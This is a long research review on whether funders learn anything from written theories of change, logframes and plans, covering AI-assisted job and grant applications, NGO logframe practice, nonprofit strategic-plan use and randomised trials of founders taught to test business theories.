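The best evidence on what a reviewer can learn from a written proposal comes from outside grantmaking. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short tasks. It scored each proposal mainly on how closely the applicant had tailored it to the job. Before ChatGPT, a well-tailored proposal (one standard deviation above average) helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers had reason to value tailoring because it showed effort, and applicants who put in more effort were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

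After language models spread, the same difference in tailoring was worth about $15, and it no longer predicted a five-star job. The time an applicant spent on the proposal still predicted one, but employers couldn't see how long that was. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower for tailoring. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written proposals carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often. Both figures are model estimates, and nobody has observed a change of that size.

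*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) looked at the same website and found that the correlation between tailoring a cover letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52% after the AI tool arrived. Workers who had written the least tailored letters gained the most from the tool. *Labor market signals* (2026) likewise found that language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters most and made letters less informative.

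Grant applications differ from these in important ways. The average Freelancer.com proposal before ChatGPT was 89 words long and took a minute and a half, while a theory of change can take days and a funder may discuss it with the applicant. The closest study of grants is *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which used confidential NIH and NSF proposals from two American universities and compared each researcher's proposals with others by the same person. At NIH, proposals with high AI involvement were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low involvement, and at NSF there was no difference. At both agencies, proposals with more AI involvement were more similar to what the agency had recently funded.

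That last result should worry a funder that wants to know what an applicant really thinks. But these are correlations, and Qian and colleagues did not test whether good proposals have become worse predictors of good research. At NIH, grants with more AI involvement led to about 5% more papers in their first year or two, though not to more highly cited ones, so there is no sign yet that reviewers were picking worse projects.

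AI might help reviewers in some cases. The economist Bo Cowgill argues in Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that when writing takes less effort, differences between applicants can become either harder or easier to see, depending on the conditions. Cui and colleagues' data contain a hint of the second effect. Workers who had written better letters before the tool was available spent longer editing its drafts, and longer editing was associated with more job offers.

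### What is harder to fake

A reviewer learns more from evidence that is easy for a planner to produce and hard for anyone else, such as answers in an interview. She can ask the police charity which step it is least sure of, and what it would do if commanders punished officers for recording more crimes. People who have argued about this for weeks can answer at once, but people who hired a consultant to write the document may struggle. If 80% of planners and 20% of non-planners answer well, a good answer raises the chance that the applicant is a planner from 51% to 81%. These percentages are again invented. Applicants can rehearse for questions they expect, so the reviewer should vary the questions.

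References and site visits help because the information comes from someone other than the applicant. A police officer who took an earlier course can say whether anything changed at the station afterwards. Some of the foundations in Mika's 2024 survey were relaxed about AI because they already visited applicants and went through their accounts. Schambra's trip to the car park is another check of this kind, and it requires almost nothing from the charity.

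A track record is also hard to fake, and employers on Freelancer.com relied on it more when cover letters became less useful. Cui and colleagues found that the link between a worker's reputation score and getting a reply grew by 22%. Relying on track records favours established applicants over new ones. It is also an incomplete substitute for the letters. Galdin and Silbert estimated that reputation and the other visible facts about a worker explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

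Evidence that the applicant has dropped a project is more specific. If the charity can produce the minutes of a meeting at which it ended an earlier course because complaints hadn't risen, the reviewer knows that it once changed course when an assumption failed. A charity that doesn't plan this way would have to forge the minutes or actually close something down. However, charities will only volunteer such evidence if they trust the funder not to count it against them.

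New organisations can also make dated predictions. The charity could write that recorded complaints at the ten pilot stations will rise by a third by next March, and that it will stop the courses if they don't. Anyone can produce such a sentence in seconds with a language model, so the funder learns something from it only if someone checks the figures in March and the result affects the grant.

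## What happens to the document after the grant is made

Once the money arrives, the people who wrote the plan have a project to run, and many of them stop looking at the plan. The most detailed evidence dates from around 2000 to 2005 and is about the logframe, the document donors then held organisations to. It mostly concerns non-governmental organisations (NGOs), the charities and other non-profits that carry out much of the world's aid work.

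Sida, the Swedish government's aid agency, wanted new guidelines for how Swedish NGOs should report results, so it commissioned a review of how NGOs in general used the logframe. The review, *The use and abuse of the logical framework approach* (Bakewell and Garbutt, 2005), drew on existing literature and a questionnaire answered by 18 organisations, including donors, European NGOs, NGOs in developing countries and consultancies. Bakewell and Garbutt followed up some of the responses by telephone. They promised everyone anonymity because they wanted to hear what people really did with logframes.

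Bakewell and Garbutt's study was small, and Sida's brief allowed at most 120 hours for it. They heard from only one or two people in each organisation and interviewed only headquarters staff. Many respondents were existing contacts or had chosen to fill in the questionnaire, so the study can't show how common any practice was. Relying on headquarters staff probably made the findings too favourable, because managers with many projects to follow liked having a short summary of each, while the answers suggested that people closer to the work were less convinced.

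### Filed at the start

Respondents meant different things when they said they used the logframe. Some meant a formal planning procedure that ended in a completed matrix. Others valued it as a way of thinking and didn't always produce the matrix. Others used the name to satisfy donors, and one NGO said it called its planning method a logframe only because its donor required it. All of them could truthfully have answered yes if asked whether they used a logframe.

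Most organisations used the document explicitly only at the planning stage. DFID was unusual in routinely comparing a project's progress with its logframe. One respondent explained that elsewhere the document became important again when headquarters or the donor wanted to see it.

Bakewell and Garbutt describe three roles that an NGO could play in planning. As a facilitator, it brought everyone concerned into workshops to agree on the logframe together. As a translator, it planned with them by another method, and its staff then rewrote the result as a logframe in the office. As a buffer, it kept the logframe away from the field, reworked projects to include the donor's buzzwords, and later wrote its reports in the office from its own monitoring. In the police-training example, a facilitator would get officers, commanders and women's groups to fill in the logframe, while a buffer would never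 tell the trainers that it existed.

Facilitating sounds like the best of these, but it took so much negotiation that some NGOs found nobody wanted to reopen the finished logframe. Another NGO spent two years putting one together for a water project. Staff could in theory revise a logframe during the project, but they rarely did. One donor official reported encouraging NGOs to review their logframes, but also thought a well-designed one wouldn't need changing. Hearing both remarks would probably discourage an NGO from making revisions.

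### Brought out for reports

In *Management standards and development practice in the South African aid chain*, Bornstein (2003) drew on interviews, field visits and documents from 40 organisations working in South Africa. She concluded that donors' requirements generally placed a heavy burden on local NGOs and did little to achieve their stated aims. The full research report, *Negotiating aid* (Bornstein 2005), compares planning at 14 NGOs, 13 of which worked directly with logframes, mostly because donors expected it. Staff at these NGOs put a lot of effort into drafting the logframe, then went back to it mainly when they had to write a progress report. Field staff often worked from simpler indicators, and a manager turned their information into the donor's format. One programme manager said he knew nothing about logframes, although his organisation's plans and donor reports were set out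 like one.

Reporting took up a lot of time. One organisation counted the hours it spent on donors, including workshops and meetings, and got 230 in less than a month, which is more than one full-time job. A project manager elsewhere said that reporting now took 60% of his time, though he had once spent most of it on programmes. These are probably extreme cases, and the figures include work beyond the logframe. NGOs suspected that donors didn't read most of the reports, and some donors admitted it.

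Donors wanted to see progress every six months, but the changes they were paying for usually took longer. Some staff responded by "doctoring the reports". One interviewee recommended setting targets lower than you could achieve, because this impressed funders. At a housing NGO that the researchers call the Kapa Housing Project, reports to some donors went through an umbrella body, which commented on the format rather than the work. The director eventually had one person write all the proposals and reports. This saved the architects and engineers time, but it meant that the people who knew what had gone wrong no longer wrote the reports.

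Bornstein's research was part of a study that also covered Britain and Uganda. In *The Aid Chain* (2006), which covers all three countries, Wallace, Bornstein and Chapman argue that the aid sector had spread a technical style of management that left no room for thinking about power or cultural differences. In an overview of the same research, *Is the way aid is disbursed through NGOs promoting a development practice*, Wallace and Chapman describe how people at each level "corrected" a proposal to suit the next level up, so that the version that reached the donor was often far from what the community had first asked for. The field staff who had to carry it out were the lowest paid and often had the least training. It isn't surprising if they didn't treat the document as their own plan.

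These publications share researchers and fieldwork, and Bakewell and Garbutt cite Bornstein, so they do not independently confirm each other. The South African team also suspected from the start that logframes were peripheral to the real work. However, they reported plenty of favourable comments, and the people they quote were describing their own jobs.

### The evaluator's yardstick

The logframe becomes important again when somebody evaluates the project. Bakewell and Garbutt found that donors usually hired outside evaluators and asked them to use the logframe's indicators as benchmarks. The evaluators had not taken part in the planning, so they had to fill the gaps with their own assumptions and the donor's, which they had usually heard before they met the project's staff.

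An evaluator who works this way will miss whatever the planners didn't foresee. Bakewell and Garbutt cite an education project whose most striking success came in areas outside the plan and so was very hard to report. If the police officers in the example recorded no more complaints after their training than before, but started driving women to a shelter, an evaluator who had only the station logbooks would report that the training had failed.

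A good result doesn't guarantee another grant either. One South African project had three years of funding to teach about 80 people over 50 to read and write. The donor then moved on to other NGOs in line with its strategic priorities, and the project had to close, though the researchers don't suggest that the classes had gone badly.

### A plan that kept the supporters together

*Is Good Policy Unimplementable?* (Mosse, 2004) follows the plan for a farming project in western India, which began in 1992 with British aid money and was run by a large fertiliser cooperative. Mosse, an anthropologist, was a consultant to the project for more than twelve years. Under the plan, poor farmers from the Bhil tribal communities would decide what they needed, and this would make the work more effective and longer lasting.

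The word "participation" was vague enough to suit everyone. It helped the British ministry answer critics who wanted aid to focus on the poor. The ministry's social and technical advisers could both support it because the word could mean either empowerment or market research. The cooperative wanted prestige and good relations with the Indian government, and a famous participatory project brought both. Mosse concludes that the main function of a project design is to win and keep political support, "to legitimize rather than to orientate practice".

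The cooperative's budget categories, approval procedures and targets had more influence on what staff did. Farmers were most concerned about soil fertility, cattle fodder and water for irrigation, but the village planning exercises always focused on soil erosion and earthworks to stop it. Earthworks were easy to count, used up the budget and gave villagers paid work. Staff who spent too long finding out what people needed appeared to be underperforming. Visitors then took the neat earthworks as evidence that participation was working.

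In 1995 evaluators complained that the project had too much participation and too little impact. The ministry's review team then insisted on a new logframe. The project's stated purpose changed from developing a participatory approach to achieving sustainable improvements in livelihoods. The reviewers wanted a clearer account of how participation produced benefits, but they did not ask the project to change what it did.

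Studies by Mosse and others found that villagers thought the project had done them a lot of good, but the studies didn't examine whether participation had contributed. Villagers might have gained just as much from an efficient organisation that handed out seed, credit and paid work without consulting anyone. Around 1998 the ministry, by then called DFID, went ahead with a second phase costing £25 million. People did revise this logframe, but they did so to fit the donor's new thinking and left the doubtful link untested.

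Mosse says that describing events in terms of the official model had become a habit, one he shared, and he doesn't accuse anyone of duplicity. His account covers one project, and he calls it an "interested interpretation". Parts of it fit his general claim less well. In one of the most successful programmes, farmers helped to select and breed better varieties of rice and maize, which is close to what the design had promised. Mosse attributes this success to how well the programme suited a marketing organisation, but the design may deserve some of the credit. He also accepts that the money would not have gone to Bhil villages without the aid policy the design appealed to, so a plan that did little to guide the work could still be well worth having for the villagers.

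### NGOs that chose to use it

Some organisations used the logframe without a donor requiring it. One grant-making NGO told Bakewell and Garbutt that it used the approach for all its projects, although only a minority of its money came from donors. At another NGO, which had recently introduced the approach, staff were signing up for training because they liked the thinking process, though they still disliked the matrix. Others said it stopped "woolly thinking".

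One Swedish NGO conceded that Sida's requirements were quite relaxed, but still insisted on logframes from its own partners because it saw no other way to manage its grants. Since the NGO was acting as a funder, this is weaker evidence that logframes help the people doing the work, but it does suggest that donors are not solely to blame. Bakewell and Garbutt found NGOs reluctant to use the flexibility that some donors offered, and even more reluctant to pass it on.

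In South Africa, some managers told Bornstein's team that the logframe had got them to think about outcomes, whereas their earlier plans had mostly been about activities. One organisation persuaded all its donors to accept a single, simplified format for proposals and reports, and was happy to work with it. Few people supported the logframe wholeheartedly, and those who did tended to be managers.

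The strongest evidence that organizations keep using the document comes from *Accounting for International Development Non-Governmental Organizations (NGOs)* (Martinez, 2014), a study of NGOs in Guatemala and El Salvador. It found that the logframe began as a tool for designing projects and became a way of controlling strategy, daily operations and budgets. But people can control a project with a logframe without ever questioning the reasoning behind it.

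### Three reasons for leaving a plan in the file

When staff never open the plan, it may be because they never meant to follow it, because they meant to but lacked the means, or because conditions changed and following it would have been a mistake. A funder that sees only the reports will struggle to tell these cases apart, but they do different kinds of damage.

Bakewell and Garbutt report a fairly clear case of a document that nobody meant to use. An international NGO's team in Latin America sent its partners a spreadsheet of complicated indicators and asked them to select the ones they contributed to. Some partners hired consultants to fill in the forms, guessing correctly that the NGO would never be able to process all the information. This kind of pretence requires staff time or consultants' fees for every report as well as for the application. The funded organisation may lose little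 learning, because it can have its own ways of finding out how the work is going, as the buffer NGOs did. The funder loses more, because it learns about a project that exists only on paper. Any evaluator it sends will measure the work against targets that nobody was trying to reach, or that somebody set low enough to be sure of reaching.

This case turned out better than most because the regional team later settled on a very small set of indicators that it could take from reports its partners were already writing.

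Other organisations lack the means to follow their plans. Bornstein's team studied an international NGO, which they call PEOPLE, that wanted all its offices to plan around the whole livelihood of a poor household. Staff were supposed to use this approach throughout a project, but in many programmes they dropped it after an initial assessment of the community. They blamed shortages of money, time and trained staff. Some also didn't believe in the approach, so the reasons for dropping a plan can overlap.

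The first assessments could be very informative. In one place, PEOPLE discovered that its local partner had worked in a community for three years without knowing about another active organisation there. But according to an internal document, many attempts to apply the approach to existing programmes had overwhelmed staff with data and changed little in the work. Such attempts take a lot of staff time, and most of what staff learn goes unused because nobody has time to act on it.

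Funders can cause this problem themselves. Staff at the Kapa Housing Project said that donors' funding categories didn't cover work such as surveys and baseline studies, which record conditions before a project starts. If a donor requires indicators of change but won't pay for a baseline, the NGO can't properly provide them. The donor may also draw the wrong conclusion from the evaluation. Suppose the police charity planned to visit every station after the course to help officers use their training, but had no money for travel. If complaints don't rise, the evaluator may conclude that training doesn't work, when the charity never made the visits that might have made it work.

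Sometimes an organisation should abandon its plan. Bakewell and Garbutt describe a partner organisation in Central America whose logframe included a new building to expand a social business. The business turned out to be losing money, but the partner took the plan seriously and still felt bound to build it. It nearly wasted the money before eventually coming to the NGO to "beg for clearance" to postpone.

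In India, Mosse thought the villagers' gains arguably depended on the project staying and expanding, although its design called for the villagers to become independent of it. When DFID tried to impose its policy more strictly in the second phase, it moved the project from the cooperative to a separate trust. It also wanted the work to quadruple in size. Mosse says the early effects were disastrous, partly because the changes broke up working relationships that the design had never mentioned.

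When a change of plan is sensible, getting permission is the main demand on staff time, and it takes longer if many people spent months agreeing on the original. If staff make the change quietly and go on reporting against the old plan, learning suffers because nobody records which assumption failed. An evaluator who treats the logframe as a contract will also mark them down for a good decision. An organisation that expects trouble over a change has a reason to keep quiet about it or to carry on with the wrong plan. At The Asia Foundation, for example, some staff worried that revising a theory would cause trouble with a donor.

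Staff who drop an activity because they checked an assumption and found it false are also using the theory of change. A funder that counts only completed courses can't distinguish this from neglect unless the police charity noted briefly at the time which assumption failed and how it found out.

Bakewell and Garbutt wanted donors to go further and agree only on the goal and the initial activities, then review the results with the people affected before choosing the next steps. Donors would no longer penalise organisations whose activities hadn't worked as planned, only those that failed to learn. The two consultants admitted the idea needed considerably more work and doubted that donors under pressure to justify their budgets would accept it. It would also be harder to enforce than a list of outputs, because the funder would have to understand the project well enough to tell a good reason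 for changing course from an excuse.

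## How many plans go unused

Aid workers' accounts of unused plans can't show how often plans go unused. The best count comes from American nonprofits and covers strategic plans, not theories of change. A strategic plan sets out what an organisation wants to achieve over the next few years and how, but it can leave out why the work should achieve those goals. Nonprofits often write strategic plans, like theories of change, because a funder wants to see them.

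### Strategic plans in the San Francisco Bay Area

For *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 charities from a random sample in and around San Francisco, usually for 90 minutes to two and a half hours. Three-quarters of the organisations they approached took part, a high rate for this kind of research. About half had budgets below $200,000 a year.

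The interviewers asked leaders whether their organisation produced a strategy or planning document, and 93 said it did or they were writing their first. The interviewers then asked what had prompted the plan, who had worked on it and how it helped. Bromley and colleagues could classify 80 of the answers.

Of the 80 organisations, 24 (30%) had a plan but did not use it in their daily work, a pattern known as symbolic adoption. Some of their directors couldn't find the plan or remember what was in it. The director of a youth centre thought planning was helpful "because it's what other people want", and added, "I don't really get it yet." In 49 organisations (61%), planning had become a regular part of the work. The head of one youth group compared it to the continual painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. Bromley and colleagues point out that the usual version of decoupling theory would predict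 more unused plans.

The 30% figure is inexact because it leaves out 13 of the 93 organisations. The researchers dropped them because the director didn't know enough about the plan or wouldn't say enough about it, and a director who can't describe a plan probably doesn't use it much. If all 13 plans were unused, the share would be 40%. If none were, it would be 26%. An organisation could also fall into both categories, and at least seven fell into neither.

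Two of the researchers separately classified a sample of the interviews by how organisations used their plans, and they agreed 74% of the time. If they had assigned the categories at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed a little under half the time. Their agreement was well above chance, but many individual cases could have been classified differently.

These findings also rely on what directors said. Directors are more likely to exaggerate their use of a plan than to understate it, and their staff might have given a different account. The true share of unused plans may therefore be higher than 30%.

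Even in the 49 organisations that had made planning part of their work, directors had no firm evidence that it brought them closer to their goals. Bromley and colleagues call this "symbolic implementation". One director said the result was "just a lame document", although the organisation had involved 8,000 people in the process.

### Whether writing for a funder leads to shelving

Of the 80 directors, who could give more than one reason for planning, 71 (89%) gave a short-term reason, often a funder's demand. One director recalled being told by a programme director at the Hewlett Foundation that the organisation needed a plan, and said, "So we did it, of course." The category also includes directors who wanted to raise their organisation's profile or sort out a personnel policy, so fewer than 89% were responding to a funder.

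If writing for a funder led to shelving, short-term reasons should be more common among the unused plans. Bromley and colleagues found almost no difference:

| | Plan left daily work alone (24) | Planning became part of the work (49) |
|---|---|---|
| Director gave a short-term reason, often a funder | 88% | 90% |
| Director saw planning as a normal part of management | 4% | 22% |
| People other than the director and board took part | 67% | 90% |
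| Organisation planned at regular intervals | 38% | 69% |
| Director had been in post two years or less | 50% | 31% |

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because only three directors in the first group and five in the second lacked a short-term reason to plan. That is too few to show what organisations would do if nobody pressed them to plan. But a plan with an unpromising start can still become part of the work. Of the plans written for a short-term reason, 44 became part of the work and 21 did not change daily work.

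Staff participation made more difference. The director and board had worked alone on eight of the 24 unused plans, but on only five of the other 49. Bromley and colleagues think that staff who help to write a plan feel it belongs to them. That is plausible, but a director who means to use a plan also has more reason to involve staff in writing it, so causation could run the other way.

Some of the 24 had meant to follow their plans. The leader of an infertility support group described making decisions that the group then couldn't afford to carry out: "They were just fantasies." A choir's plan failed in the economic downturn of the early 2000s. The count of 24 also includes directors who never took the plan seriously, and nobody has published separate figures for the two groups.

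### Measuring for funders and finding it useful

A British survey also found that charities could benefit from work they had started for funders. In *Making an Impact*, Ní Ógáin, Lumley and Pritchard (2012) reported on telephone interviews with 1,000 UK charities. All three worked for New Philanthropy Capital (NPC), a think tank and consultancy that encourages charities to measure their results. The survey was mostly about measurement and covered planning documents only briefly. Only 7% of the charities had used a theory of change, and 80% had used none of the planning models on NPC's list.

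Three-quarters of the charities (755) measured the results of at least some of their work, and most of those were putting more effort into it than five years before. Of the charities that had increased their efforts, 52% cited a change in funders' requirements, and only 5% said they had wanted to improve their services. But when the interviewers asked all 755 how they had benefited from measurement, the most common answer was better services (25%), and only 10% mentioned more funding. NPC's chief executive wrote in the foreword that it was as if charities had to be "cajoled" into something that turned out to be good for them.

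This is encouraging for funders, but the two figures are hard to compare directly. The 5% comes from a question about why charities had *increased* their efforts. A charity that had always measured its results to improve its services would have had no reason to give that answer. The 25% is also a minority, and it is the opinion of people who had already put time and money into measurement. NPC did not check whether the services had improved.

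The comparison between sources of income is more convincing. Among charities that had increased their efforts and were funded mainly by government, 68% gave funders' requirements as a reason. The figure was 33% for those that relied on foundations and 19% for those that relied on individual donors, whose own leaders more often prompted the increase. So charities do seem to respond to their funders. American funders make similar demands. When Indiana University surveyed 1,036 nonprofits in the state in 2017, almost two-thirds had evaluated their programmes in the past three years, including two-fifths who said their funders required it.

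### Going beyond what outsiders asked for

*Organizational Supererogation and the Transformation of Nonprofit Accountability* (Horvath, 2023) followed the same 200 Bay Area nonprofits up to 2016. It uses the original interviews from 2003 to 2005, a later survey, a second round of interviews and 2,391 tax filings.

In the early interviews, 65% of the leaders said they had to report to outsiders, and 74% of those saw a major mismatch between their own idea of success and the one they had to report on. The director of an after-school club described teaching 35 children to take their pulse before they could play basketball, because an evaluation required it. The director of a family therapy organisation called many of the assessments funders demanded "a lot of baloney".

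Horvath found that organisations with this attitude generally complied and then disclosed much more than they had to. Decoupling theory would predict that they would report as little as possible and otherwise carry on as before. The median description of the year's achievements in their tax returns grew from five lines in 2002 to twelve in 2015. One accountant advised a client against publishing complete transcripts of its meetings. By 2016, 52% of the nonprofits had hired researchers to evaluate their programmes or added evaluation to somebody's job. The director of one eldercare organisation hired a full-time researcher, although funders and state agencies had said for years that programmes for old people were too hard to measure.

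Horvath's explanation for this is that the nonprofits resented the forms but believed in being accountable, so they used the same tools to report on what mattered to them. Meyer (2025), in *Breaking Good?*, reviews three decades of research on business-like methods in nonprofits and describes a similar change in the field as a whole, from early alarm to a more mixed view of their effects.

Horvath's study is relevant to theories of change because it found that people who dislike a requirement don't always respond with an empty document. But it measured disclosure, and a charity can write twelve lines about its training courses without consulting its plan. Some of the extra text may be advertising, although some nonprofits also published their failures, such as a theatre's poor handling of sexual harassment complaints. Horvath's later survey got replies from 108 of the 171 nonprofits still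 in the sample, and those that remained and replied may have been the keener ones.

Horvath found little decoupling in the same sample where Bromley and colleagues had found 24 unused plans. The two results can both be right, because a report describes work that has already happened, while a plan is supposed to affect what happens next. An organisation could report very openly on its past work and still ignore its plan.

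### Websites and survey answers

A funder may hope to tell from an organisation's public statements whether it really plans and evaluates its work. In *Decoupling Under Scrutiny*, Brandtner (2021) compared what Bay Area nonprofits had told researchers about their management practices with five million words from their websites. An earlier conference version, *Managing the Magic*, covered 175 organisations.

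Nonprofits' websites often did not match their survey answers. Some nonprofits sounded more businesslike on their websites than in the survey, particularly if they had tangible goals. Those that had professional staff or evaluated their work were less likely to embellish. But nonprofits rated by outside agencies tended to play down their management practices. A charity that says nothing in public about outcomes and assumptions may therefore have a plan that its staff use every week.

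Brandtner compared what organisations told the public with what they told researchers. This can show that an organisation is inconsistent, but not which version is true. He also looked at management practices in general, so his results don't show what share of plans go unused.

The three studies by Bromley, Horvath and Brandtner are also less independent than they appear. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *When Nonprofits Act Like Businesses, Transparency Improves* says Brandtner and Horvath were on the team that returned to the original nonprofits in 2016. Horvath says the sample resembles American nonprofits overall in age, size and activity, but nobody seems to have repeated the count of unused plans elsewhere.

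### What an updated document shows

National surveys cover more organisations in less detail. For *State of Evaluation 2012* (2012), Innovation Network, a consultancy that helps nonprofits with evaluation, counted the nonprofits that had the basics in place, meaning they evaluated their work, rated their own capacity for evaluation as at least medium, had a logic model or similar document, and had updated it within the past year. It repeated the count for *State of Evaluation 2016* (2016).

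| | 2012: organisations left | 2012: share of the row above | 2016: share of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey question | 535 | | |
| Evaluated their work | 483 | 90% | 92% |
| Had medium or high capacity | 359 | 74% | 83% |
| Had a logic model or similar | 209 | 58% | 62% |
| Had updated it within a year | 149 | 71% | 74% |

Innovation Network put the share of organisations that passed every test at 28% in both 2012 and 2016. Multiplying its figures for the individual tests gives 28% for 2012 but 35% for 2016. Many people skipped the later questions in 2016, and Innovation Network may have counted them as having failed.

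Most of the other 72% dropped out of the 2012 count before the last step, because they didn't evaluate their work, lacked the capacity or had no document, so the 72% is not the share with unused plans. Only 60 of the 209 organisations (29%) had a logic model and had left it alone for a year. That is close to the share of unused plans in the Bay Area, but the two figures measure different things.

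An updated logic model is poor evidence that staff use it. Suppose the police-training charity applies to a health foundation and adds a box saying that less violence will mean fewer injuries. It has updated its logic model without changing its courses. The mediation programme in Sri Lanka gained new goals in this way as donors' priorities changed. Staff can also use a logic model without updating it, if they check it every few months and find that it still holds.

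People do read updates to a theory of change as a sign of use. *Social Sector Measurement* (2013), a commentary by the American consultancy Bridgespan, took the 2012 figures to mean that fewer than half of nonprofits were "using measurement to adjust their programs at least annually". But the survey had asked about revising the document, which doesn't show whether anyone then adjusted a programme.

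The 2012 survey also provides rare data on when organisations write these documents. Of 234 organisations that developed logic models, 76% did so before the programme began and about a quarter did so during it or afterwards. The share that wrote a logic model to fit activities they had already chosen could be much higher, because the 76% would include a charity that settled on training courses, wrote a logic model for the grant application and then started the courses.

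These surveys probably make nonprofits look more diligent than they are. In 2016, Innovation Network sent 37,440 invitations and got 1,125 replies (3%), mostly from executives. Larger organisations replied more often than small ones, and people who answer a survey about evaluation probably care about it. Of those who answered the relevant question, 58% said they had a logic model or theory of change, and 44% had created or revised one in the past year. NPC's telephone survey found far fewer such documents in Britain, even though it also overrepresented large charities. Some of the difference may be real, but much of it probably comes from who answered and the wording of the question.

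Asking people whether they use something doesn't work very well either. In 2012, all 450 organisations that answered the question said they used their evaluation findings. But in 2016, only 69% disagreed with the statement that most of the data they collected went unused.

### Whether funders use them

Critics who call these documents a ritual also say that funders don't use them. The nearest figures are about foundations' own planning. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research group, surveyed chief executives at American foundations that gave away at least $5 million a year (Brock 2012, *Data Point*). Of these foundations, 29% used a logic model or theory of change to guide all of their work, 40% used one to guide some of it, and 31% used neither. Some of that 31% may still have asked their grantees for one, but Brock gives no figures on that.

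Chief executives' claims to use theories of change should be read with some caution. *A survey of theories of change within philanthropy* (2004) found that only 54% of the American foundations it covered were familiar with the term, yet 86% said they used at least one. People can have a theory without knowing the name for it, but many also claimed to use all five types on a list, which were not supposed to be used together.

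Only a minority of grantees believe that funders ignore what they send. In the 2012 surveys, 21% of the American respondents and 17% of the British charities agreed that funders tended to ignore evaluation results or impact data when making decisions. The respondents were guessing, since they can't see how funders decide, and they were asked about results, which a funder has more reason to read than a plan. No one running these surveys asked grant reviewers whether they would have chosen the same projects without the theory of change.

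### Surveys since 2020

More recent surveys have the same gap. *Impact Rising* (2024) reports that 45% of organisations working against human trafficking have a theory of change and 47% a logic model, but it doesn't report how many use them. *Learning and Evaluation* (2025), by the American membership body Grantmakers for Effective Organizations, reports that 96% of grantmakers evaluated their work at least occasionally between 2022 and 2024, up from 77% in the organisation's 2017 study. The increase could mean that more grantmakers check their theories of change against results, or only that more commission evaluations.

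No survey from 2020 to 2026 appears to measure directly whether staff use a theory of change. An interviewer could easily ask programme managers when they last opened the document and what they decided afterwards, or ask them to name its riskiest assumption before showing it to them. Until someone does this on a large scale, the closest thing to a direct count is still the 24 strategic plans out of 80, from interviews more than twenty years old.

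## When a required theory of change improves the work

A charity can write a theory of change only because a funder requires one and still end up with a better project. Most of the Bay Area strategic plans that were started for a short-term reason, often a funder's demand, became part of the organizations' work. Among the British charities that measured their results, the benefit named most often was better services.

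Suppose the police-training charity has a month to send a funder its theory of change. The director asks her staff why the courses should lead officers to record more complaints. The head trainer says officers have never learned to take a statement. The helpline manager says they know how, but stop writing when the station commander is in the room. The two have worked together for years without noticing that they disagree, because both support the courses. They decide to visit three stations and ask 20 officers to take down a mock complaint. If most do it well, more training is unlikely to help, and the charity can work on the commanders instead or drop the project before spending much on it.

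The staff could have had this argument at any time. The funder gave them a deadline and a sentence that somebody had to finish.

This can easily go wrong. If the director writes the document alone, she never hears from the helpline manager. The Bay Area plans were more likely to be used when staff had helped to write them. Even when everyone takes part, people who want a grant will tend to settle on wording that nobody minds, so someone needs the job of objecting. Colleagues in The Asia Foundation's Philippines office did this for each other. Valters (2015), in *Theories of Change*, suggests a skilled facilitator who keeps coming back, rather than a consultant who writes the document and leaves.

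The charity also has to be free to act on what it finds. Serious learning can mean revising budgets, changing staff or stopping a programme. Valters observes that staff see such changes as a risk to their careers, their reputations and future bids. If the funder will treat a change of plan as a failure, the charity has a reason not to visit the stations.

### Business plans written for outsiders

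The closest evidence on whether writing or testing a plan changes what people do comes from new businesses. Karlsson and Honig (2009), in *Judging a business by its cover*, followed six young firms in a Swedish university's business incubator for five years. They conducted 37 interviews with founders, employees, bankers and advisers and compared the answers with the firms' documents. Four of the firms wrote business plans but never updated them.

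A founder of a media firm called the firm's plan a real tool and said they wanted to keep revising it, but a partner later admitted that nobody had looked at it since they wrote it. The founder of a stock-trading firm was proud of his plan but couldn't find it, even after three reminders over two years.

Writing for outsiders seems to have made the thinking worse for the founders of one IT firm. They began with an idea for a website for students at their own university. After an incubator manager encouraged them to think bigger, they wrote a plan for a national site to attract venture capital, knowing that parts of it were exaggerated. When an investor offered only to match whatever they put in themselves, they decided the risk was too great and never went back to the plan. They later called this period their "delusions of grandeur".

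The outsiders made little use of the plans either. A banker liked the media firm's plan but said she couldn't base a loan decision on anything in it, because she went by collateral, personal income and track record. An investor in another firm skimmed its plan and asked for one page on the year's main events and the next year's direction. The founders had felt pressure to write a plan, mostly from the business school and the incubator, but nobody with money at stake kept asking about it.

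Karlsson and Honig studied six small firms on one floor of one building, which can't show what usually happens. The study also can't rule out that writing a plan helped the founders at the time, since people can learn from drafting a document even if they have no further use for it.

In a larger Swedish study, *Revisiting the influence of institutional forces on the written business plan*, Hopp, Greene and colleagues (2018) reanalysed data on 396 people who were starting businesses. Honig and Karlsson, who first analysed the data in 2004, also co-wrote the new study. Founders who had written a formal plan for outside readers were more likely to still be in business during the two years of interviews, but no more likely to have made a profit. Hopp and colleagues concluded that planning leads to "persistence only".

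That may not be good for a funder, because a founder with a plan and the respectability it brings may just take longer to give up on a weak idea.

### Founders trained to test a theory

In *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024) report four randomised trials with 759 firms, most of them very new, in Milan, Turin and London. All the founders took a free course that taught the same techniques, including customer interviews, surveys and a one-page chart of the business with nine boxes. The control group could use these as they liked. Instructors pushed the other group to explain why the contents of the boxes should produce something customers would value, turn the explanation into hypotheses, and test them. The two groups' approaches differed much as a logic model differs from a theory of change.

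One founder in the London trial sold consumer electronics. His theory was that customers knew little about technology and only wanted to solve a particular problem. He tested it by advertising some of his memory cards as solutions for specific devices and the rest as ordinary products. The cards advertised for specific devices sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

Research assistants called the founders about once a month, for up to 16 months, to ask what they had changed and how much they had earned. The table shows how the founders trained to use a theory differed from the control group.

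| Trial | Firms | Difference in share that dropped their idea (percentage points) | Difference in average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 | +€10,799 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 | +€1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 | +€3,254 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 | +€12,228 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 | +€6,999 |

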